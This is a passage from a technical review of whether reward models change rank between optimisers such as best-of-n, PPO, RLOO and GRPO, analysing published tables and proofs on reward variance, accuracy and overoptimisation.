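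### Why equally good fits do not rule out an interaction

To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes and recorded the highest mean gold gain that each optimiser reached. They then fitted a straight line, a + b√(log M), to ten dataset sizes for each combination. R² is the share of the variation in these peaks that the line accounts for:

| Proxy size | Best-of-n | Exponential tilting |
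|---|---|---|
| **0.6 billion** | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| **1.7 billion** | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| **4 billion** | 0.972 | 0.970 |

With noisy labels, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies. The authors conclude that their law is robust to the choice of optimiser. This is reasonable for the shape of the curves, but the optimisers may still differ in performance, and the difference may vary between proxies.

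R² measures how close the points are to their own line, whatever its slope and height. Suppose the peaks lie exactly on 0.2 + 0.3√(log M) for best-of-n and exactly on 0.5 + 0.2√(log M) for tilting. Both fits have an R² of 1, but tilting is better with 600 comparisons (1.01 against 0.96) and best-of-n is better with 300,000 (1.27 against 1.21). The lines cross at about 8,100 comparisons, well inside the range of the experiment.

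The paper doesn't report the slopes and intercepts or test whether they differ between optimisers. Comparing them would show whether the optimiser's effect changes with the amount of data. To see whether that effect changes with proxy size, we would apply the ranking check for two optimisers to the six peaks at the same number of comparisons.

We might expect little difference between these two optimisers, because both select from the same 8,192 responses per prompt and each stops at its own gold peak. Khalaf and colleagues also found that a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of responses is almost identical to tilting. When the proxy scores are uniformly distributed and the two methods reach the same mean proxy reward, their KL distances from the starting policy differ by at most 0.007. Tilting in the experiments used raw proxy scores, which need not be uniform, so the two methods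 could agree less closely there.

Tilting also leaves out much of what could make RL behave differently, since it trains no policy and has no critic to destabilise. A small difference between best-of-n and tilting would therefore be weak evidence about the difference between best-of-n and PPO. Aouad and colleagues list policy training among the next settings in which to test their law.

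## Do reward models change rank when the optimiser changes in other experiments?

Reward models do change rank between best-of-n and PPO. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models with both optimisers, and the three best under best-of-n were among the six worst under PPO. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves results that explain how such a reversal can happen. Most of the other comparisons are too noisy to classify, or change something other than the optimiser.

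### Best-of-16 against PPO

RewardBench 2 tests reward models, mostly by having them pick the one good response out of four. Malik and colleagues also measured how well language models performed with each reward model, to find out whether a high score on the test predicts that a reward model will be useful.

For best-of-n, they drew 16 responses to each prompt from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They averaged the results over seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model against each reward model and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. They therefore measured the outcome as a percentage on tasks with known answers or an established judge, rather than as a gold reward model's score.

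The two averages cover different benchmarks, so we can't tell from them which optimiser is better. We can still rank the reward models under each optimiser and compare the rankings. If two reward models change places, the interaction is essential, even if we rescale each optimiser's scores with a different increasing function.

Six of the reward models allow a close comparison, because Malik and colleagues trained them all for one pass through the data at the same learning rate. Three started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a related model from Meta. Two values in a cell belong to two separate reward models with the same recipe:

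| Starting model of the reward model | Preference data | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | Tulu and Skywork | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| **Tulu** | Tulu and Skywork | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| **Llama** | Tulu only | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| **Tulu** | Tulu only | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |

With either set of preference data, the Llama-based reward models do better under best-of-16 and worse under PPO. The Tulu model scored 54.1 on the nine benchmarks before PPO, so training against the Llama-based reward models improved it by only 0.4 to 2.3 points.

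If we treat the three reward models of each type as replicates, the Llama-based ones lead by 2.1 points under best-of-16 (standard error 0.55) and trail by 4.5 under PPO (standard error 0.63). These differences are 3.9 and 7.2 standard errors from zero. With so few replicates, the cut-off for the two-sign test rises from 1.64 to about 2.4, and both differences exceed it. The grouping may have been based on these results, which would exaggerate the evidence, but the PPO gap is large.

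One objection is that the benchmarks might have caused the reversal instead of the optimisers. If the nine PPO benchmarks include the seven used for best-of-n, the Llama-based reward models would have to do about 20 points worse, on average, on the two extra benchmarks to account for the entire PPO deficit, which seems unlikely.

Another objection is that PPO may have applied more optimisation than best-of-16, which has a KL distance of at most about 1.8. A reward model could work well under light optimisation but fail under more. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run. If a little PPO had worked well with the Llama-based reward models, an early checkpoint should have scored well, provided they saved one early enough.

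Unequal tuning is a third possible explanation. Malik and colleagues reported the best result from several hyperparameter settings, without repeating runs at the chosen settings. They also tried a weaker KL penalty for the reward models that did badly, and the gap remained. The extra attempts should have helped those reward models, so tuning is unlikely to explain their worse results.

The 17 reward models form 136 pairs, of which 61 change order between the optimisers. Malik and colleagues class nine Tulu-based reward models as strong, and each of these changes order with every Llama-based one, which accounts for 27 of the 61 pairs. Among the nine strong models, 18 of the 36 pairs change order, which is what we would expect if the two optimisers' rankings were unrelated.

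Some or all of the 18 crossovers may not be real. The nine PPO scores lie between 59.5 and 60.7, while reward models with identical recipes differ by 0.8 in one case and 1.3 in another. PPO may reach about the same score with any decent reward model from the right family. The reward models' true PPO scores could be in the same order as their best-of-16 scores, in the opposite order, or almost tied.

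### The same scores on three scales

We use four pairs of reward models from the published results to check which interactions remain when the scale changes. Each cell in the next table gives the lead of the pair's first reward model over its second, under best-of-16 and then under PPO. To calculate log-odds, we treat the average score as a probability. Ranks are among all 17 reward models, separately for each optimiser. The reward models are numbered as in the paper.

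| Pair | Percentage points | Log-odds | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **13 and 8** | +4.9, −6.2 | +0.20, −0.25 | +9, −14 |
| **2 and 9** | +5.8, +0.2 | +0.23, +0.01 | +11, +2 |
| **2 and 10** | +4.0, +4.0 | +0.160, +0.165 | +9, +10.5 |
| **11 and 12** | +18.9, +16.2 | +0.92, +0.66 | +1, +1 |

Reward model 13 is Llama-based and reward model 8 is Tulu-based. Their order reverses on all three scales, as it must.

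The other pairs keep their order. The gap between reward models 2 and 10 is the same under both optimisers in percentage points, so there is no interaction on that scale, but in ranks the gap is 1.5 places larger under PPO. The gap between reward models 11 and 12 shrinks under PPO on the first two scales but is the same under both optimisers in ranks. Malik and colleagues trained both models on deliberately reversed preferences, so it is unsurprising that they come last under either optimiser.

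The percentages and log-odds are only illustrative for these three pairs, because a point on the PPO benchmarks need not equal a point on the best-of-16 benchmarks. Each optimiser also has its own ranking, so the ranks are not a single rescaling of the whole table. Neither problem affects the reversal of reward models 13 and 8, but weighting the benchmarks differently could, because each score is an average over tasks.

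### Why the spread of the scores matters for RL

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores, while RL also uses the distances between them. A reward model could therefore rank responses perfectly and still be a poor choice for RL if it gives them all nearly the same score.

Razin and colleagues analysed this for policy gradient methods, the family of RL algorithms that includes PPO and GRPO. They define reward variance as the variance of the proxy scores over the policy's responses to a given prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Moving all the scores closer together while keeping their order lowers the variance without changing the accuracy.

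When reward variance is low, the gradient used to update the policy is small, and Razin and colleagues proved that it also cannot grow quickly during training. Their general theorem gives a lower limit on the time needed to raise expected reward, whether proxy or gold, by a chosen amount. This limit is proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time 10 times as long, other things being equal.

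For best-of-n, by contrast, they showed that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because it picks the response with the highest gold reward from every set of draws.

Here is a made-up example with three responses that the starting policy produces equally often:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold reward** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Reward model A** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
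| **Reward model B** | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Reward model A has the order exactly right but hardly separates the responses. Reward model B separates them widely but puts responses 1 and 2 in the wrong order. Using exponential tilting with β = 2 as the idealised form of RL gives these mean gold rewards:

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-2** | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| **Exponential tilting** | 0.51 | 0.71 |

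A is better under best-of-2 and B is better under tilting, so this is a crossover. But if we multiply A's scores by 50, best-of-2 gives the same result and tilting gives 0.79, which is higher than B's 0.71. A is then better under both optimisers. Part of the crossover therefore comes from tilting optimising too weakly for A's scores, rather than from a fault in how A ranks responses.

### Does the variance result prove a crossover?

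It does if we combine two of Razin and colleagues' results, although only under simplified conditions. Their theorem about accuracy considers a single prompt and a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable parameter for every possible response. Training uses exact gradients in very small steps. For any starting policy, they construct two reward models:

- Reward model A is perfectly accurate, but has so little variance that reaching a chosen gain in gold reward takes as long as we like.
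- Reward model B gets almost every pair wrong, but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. It reaches the same gain within a fixed time.

We stop training as soon as B reaches the chosen gain. If we made A's variance low enough, A has not reached that gain yet, so B is better under policy gradients.

Under best-of-n with at least two draws, A never does worse than B, and it does strictly better on average if at least two of the responses other than B's favourite have different gold rewards. Sometimes the draws include both of those responses and no others. A then picks the better one and B picks the worse one, because B ranks every pair that excludes its favourite in the wrong order. Which reward model is better therefore depends on the optimiser, and no increasing rescaling of mean gold reward can remove the interaction.

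This proves that a crossover can exist, but it doesn't show that accurate reward models usually have low variance. Razin and colleagues stress that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to slow training and others to fast training.

The crossover may also disappear with further training. Without a KL penalty, exact policy gradients on a tabular policy eventually put nearly all the probability on the proxy's top-ranked response. For A, this is the response with the highest gold reward, so A eventually catches up with B or overtakes it. With a fixed KL penalty, the crossover can be permanent because training converges to the tilted policy. In the example with three responses, A would stay at 0.51 however long training continued.

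### A perfectly accurate reward model in practice

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold reward.

They trained five proxies on different mixtures of preference data and built a sixth from the gold model itself. For the sixth, they divided the gold scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept every response to the same prompt in the correct order. They then normalised all the reward models to the same overall mean and standard deviation. Three of the proxies and the gold model had these properties:

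| | Learned, only the policy's own responses | Learned, none of the policy's own responses | Perfectly accurate, low variance | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward variance** | 0.630 | 0.314 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| **Accuracy on the policy's responses** | 66.0% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| **Accuracy on responses from a standard dataset** | 63.0% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |

In three RLOO runs per reward model, the perfectly accurate model increased gold reward more slowly than the less accurate ones. The gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy (measured on both kinds of response) was higher, at 0.94. These correlations come from a few reward models, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they would probably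 differ in an ordinary collection.

The perfectly accurate reward model in Razin and colleagues' comparison must win under best-of-n, because it always picks the best draw and the learned proxies sometimes don't. It lost under RLOO at the same number of epochs, so its rank changes with the optimiser. The best-of-n result can be proved without running the experiment, but the evidence for the RLOO result is a graph of three runs.

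The gold reward itself is the best possible proxy for best-of-n, but in the first couple of epochs of RLOO, training directly on it raised gold reward less than training on one of the learned proxies did. With more training, gold reward under the learned proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

These crossovers depend on matching the runs by training time. Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models generally reach a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. If we matched the runs by KL distance instead, the accurate reward model should therefore give higher gold reward, at least while gold reward is still rising. It would then be better under both optimisers, so the crossover would disappear. The type of interaction depends on what we hold equal, as it did with the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

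Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't seem to solve the problem in practice. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it left the trends unchanged. They suggest that when reward variance is low, gradients estimated from a few samples may be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies that noise too.

Low reward variance might also explain Malik and colleagues' reversal, but their results don't isolate the cause. Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the Llama-based reward models and the Tulu policy, and found that reward models slightly favour the outputs of the model they started from. But the Llama-based reward models were better at choosing between the Tulu model's initial responses to the benchmark prompts, so they were not inaccurate on that model's outputs in general. They may have been inaccurate on the new responses that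 emerged during PPO, or on responses to the different prompts used for training. Measuring reward variance and accuracy at several PPO checkpoints would help to distinguish these explanations.

### RLOO against GRPO

Razin and colleagues also trained three smaller language models with both RLOO and GRPO, using the same four publicly available reward models each time. This is a full factorial design with three runs per cell. The table gives the gain in gold reward, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

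| Language model and optimiser | GRM-Gemma | GRM-Llama | RM-Tulu | RM-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-1B, RLOO** | 0.176 (0.006) | 0.148 (0.004) | 0.173 (0.009) | 0.108 (0.017) |
| **Pythia-1B, GRPO** | 0.131 (0.002) | 0.067 (0.014) | 0.101 (0.005) | 0.080 (0.017) |
| **Llama-3.2-1B SFT, RLOO** | 0.280 (0.003) | 0.278 (0.006) | 0.320 (0.014) | 0.274 (0.010) |
| **Llama-3.2-1B SFT, GRPO** | 0.290 (0.017) | 0.281 (0.029) | 0.274 (0.013) | 0.279 (0.004) |
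| **Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO** | 0.105 (0.003) | 0.124 (0.007) | 0.097 (0.004) | 0.101 (0.003) |
| **Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO** | 0.150 (0.009) | 0.159 (0.003) | 0.139 (0.002) | 0.140 (0.018) |

There are only two optimisers, so we can classify the interaction for each language model by comparing rankings:

- **Pythia-1B:** RLOO is better with every reward model, but GRM-Llama and RM-Gemma change places. The estimates show a crossover.
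- **Llama-3.2-1B SFT:** RM-Tulu falls from first place under RLOO to last under GRPO, so it changes places with all three of the others. The better optimiser also changes, because RLOO is ahead only with RM-Tulu.
- **Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:** GRPO is better with every reward model and the ranking stays the same, so the interaction in the estimates is removable.

None of the reversals passes the two-sign test. The strongest is between RM-Tulu and GRM-Gemma for Llama-3.2-1B SFT, where RM-Tulu leads by 0.040 (4.8 standard errors) under RLOO but trails by 0.016 (1.3 standard errors) under GRPO. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Llama leads RM-Gemma by 4.0 standard errors under RLOO but trails by 1.0 under GRPO. In both cases, the two reward models could be tied under GRPO or have the same order as under RLOO.

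The removable interaction is just as uncertain. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RM-Gemma beats RM-Tulu by 0.001 under GRPO, but the standard deviation for RM-Gemma is 0.018, so their order could easily reverse in another set of runs.

Even with more runs, the conclusions would apply only to these four released reward models.

RLOO and GRPO may rank reward models differently when each prompt gets only two responses, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments. GRPO normalises scores by the group's mean and standard deviation, so the higher-scoring of two responses always gets the same positive value and the other gets its negative, however far apart their scores are. Apart from the effect of the KL penalty, GRPO then uses only the order of the two responses, as best-of-2 does. An accurate reward model whose scores have little spread should therefore lose much less under this version of GRPO than under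 RLOO. Razin and colleagues' GRPO experiments did not include their perfectly accurate reward model, which would have been a good test of this prediction.

Larger groups in GRPO restore some information about the distances between rewards within a group, but the overall spread of rewards for each prompt still cancels. The proof of a crossover between best-of-n and exact policy gradients therefore does not automatically apply to GRPO.

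Razin and colleagues say that their analysis extends to verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and the checker awards 1 or 0, the reward variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1%. On the harder problem, best-of-100 with a perfect checker immediately raises the success rate to 63%, whereas policy gradients start slowly. This comparison involves only one reward, so it can't show a change in rank. Showing one would require a second reward, perhaps one that gives partial credit, that does worse than the checker under best-of-100 and better under RL.

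### Changing the language model instead of the optimiser

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* is partly about a different interaction, between the reward model and the language model being trained. Razin and colleagues proved that one reward model can be better for some starting policies and worse for others. In their construction, each reward model gives a high score to one good response and the same low score to all others. If a policy almost never produces the high-scoring response, nearly all its responses receive the same score, so training is slow.

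Their RLOO results show the same kind of crossover. GRM-Gemma gives a larger gain than GRM-Llama for Pythia-1B (0.176 against 0.148) but a smaller one for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (0.105 against 0.124). The differences are 6.7 and 4.3 standard errors from zero. This is fairly good evidence of a crossover, though we picked the pair after seeing the results, and three runs per cell give only a rough estimate of the standard errors. Razin and colleagues normalised gold reward separately for each language model, which changes the size of a one-point gain between language models but not the order of the reward models within each one.

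Both rows use RLOO, so this crossover can't show whether the ranking changes with the optimiser. It does mean that a comparison between optimisers should start both from the same policy, as Malik and colleagues did.

The clearest crossover in the RLOO and GRPO table is between the optimiser and the language model. Averaged over the four reward models, RLOO beats GRPO by 0.057 for Pythia-1B and loses by 0.040 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each language model, the same optimiser wins with all four reward models. Razin and colleagues used the same learning rate and KL coefficient for both optimisers, so separate tuning might change the result. GRPO also raised the proxy reward more than RLOO did for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so it seems to have applied more optimisation there. Pooling the language models could hide this interaction. If different combinations of optimiser and reward model were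 tested on different language models, it could look like an interaction between the optimiser and the reward model.

### Ensembles of reward models in 2023

Two earlier studies asked whether several reward models are better than one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a gold reward model to compare single proxies with ensembles under best-of-n and PPO. Best-of-n drew up to 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and the main PPO graph covers three random seeds. The ensembles combined their members' scores in three ways:

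- taking the mean,
- taking the lowest score (worst-case optimisation),
- taking the mean and subtracting a penalty for disagreement (uncertainty-weighted optimisation).

Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. Under PPO, the two cautious ensemble methods matched or beat the single reward model at every strength of the KL penalty. These results show no sign that ensembles and single reward models change rank when the optimiser changes.

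This is not enough to call the interaction removable. The same optimiser would also have to be better with both the ensemble and the single reward model, but the reported comparisons are between reward models under each optimiser. "Matched" also allows ties, which could make the interaction borderline.

The results do show an essential interaction between the reward model and the amount of optimisation. When 25% of the training labels were wrong, more optimisation with best-of-n eventually lowered gold reward for the mean ensemble, but raised it or left it unchanged for the cautious ensembles. Like the moving peaks in Gao and colleagues' experiments, this interaction doesn't show whether changing the optimiser changes which reward model is better.

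Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles of reward models for both RL and reranking (best-of-n). Some ensembles combined models from separate pretraining runs, while others combined models that shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The ensembles with separate pretraining outperformed those with only separate fine-tuning, and both outperformed a single reward model.

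If that order holds for RL and reranking separately, the reward models do not change rank. But a general ordering can have exceptions in individual cells, so we can't tell whether they change rank without the cell means. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that all the members of an ensemble can make similar errors, which a gold model trained on similar data might share.

### Comparisons that cannot supply the contrast

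Some well-known studies compare algorithms and preference data but do not hold a reward model fixed while changing the optimiser. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared PPO, which first trains a reward model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on those pairs. Replacing the preference data affects both algorithms, so the study can measure an interaction between algorithm and dataset, but replacing the reward model affects only PPO, so we cannot calculate the interaction contrast between optimiser and reward model. Malik and colleagues cite this study for a narrower result, that reward models with different accuracies perform similarly under PPO.

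*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov and colleagues, has the same limitation. We can calculate a reward that a directly trained policy implies, by rearranging the formula for exponential tilting:

implied reward = (1/β) × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy) + a constant for each prompt.

This implied reward comes from the trained policy. Changing the algorithm usually changes the policy and therefore the reward, so we cannot change the optimiser and keep the reward model the same.

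The outcome in that study is also a judged win rate. Win rate is not an increasing function of mean gold reward, so a crossover in win rates would not show a crossover in mean gold reward.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with performance after RL. This is a reversal between a test and an optimiser, and it would suggest a reversal between two optimisers only if the original RewardBench also predicted best-of-n performance for the same reward models. A year later, Malik and colleagues reported that kind of evidence for their own test, whose scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance across 113 reward models.

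*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why best-of-n can fail with an imperfect reward model. In the worst case that the proof constructs, best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least about 0.17 × √n × ε, where ε measures the reward model's error. With ε = 0.01, this minimum shortfall is 0.007 at n = 16 and 0.17 at n = 10,000. The same increase in ε therefore raises the minimum shortfall more when n is larger.

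Taking logarithms would remove the interaction between n and ε if the mean shortfall were exactly this product, but a lower bound on the worst case doesn't determine the cell means. Real reward models may do much better than the bound, and gold reward can peak at a different n for each. The bound also applies only to best-of-n, so it cannot show whether the ranking would change under RL.

### Verdicts

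The verdicts concern the interaction between optimiser and reward model. "Graph" marks results a paper plots. Verdicts on those results are based only on the direction the authors describe, not on values estimated from the figure.

| Comparison | Runs | Outcome | Values | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Malik and colleagues:** Llama-based and Tulu-based reward models, best-of-16 and PPO | Three reward models of each type, no repeat runs | Benchmark averages | Table | Crossover between reward models |
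| **Malik and colleagues:** nine strong Tulu-based reward models, best-of-16 and PPO | No repeat runs | Benchmark averages | Table | Undecidable; PPO scores too close |
| **Razin and colleagues:** accurate and inaccurate reward models, best-of-n and exact policy gradients | None needed | Mean gold reward | Proof | Crossover at a suitable training time |
| **Razin and colleagues:** perfectly accurate and learned reward models, best-of-n and RLOO | Three for RLOO | Mean gold reward | Proof and graph | Crossover when matched by epochs |
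| **Razin and colleagues:** RLOO and GRPO, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B SFT | Three per cell | Mean gain in gold reward | Table | Undecidable; estimates cross |
| **Razin and colleagues:** RLOO and GRPO, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Three per cell | Mean gain in gold reward | Table | Undecidable; estimates removable |
| ***Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*:** best-of-n and PPO | Three PPO seeds | Mean gold reward | Graph | Undecidable; no change of rank reported |
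| **Eisenstein and colleagues:** reranking and RL | Not used for the verdict | Reward from another model | Description | Undecidable; no change of rank reported |
| ***Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*:** best-of-n at different n | None needed | Shortfall in expected reward | Proof | Undecidable; a bound, not cell means |
| ***Unpacking DPO and PPO*:** DPO and PPO | Not applicable | Benchmark scores | Not applicable | Undecidable; DPO has no separate reward model |
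| **Rafailov and colleagues:** direct alignment algorithms | Not applicable | Judged win rate | Not applicable | Undecidable; no separate reward model |
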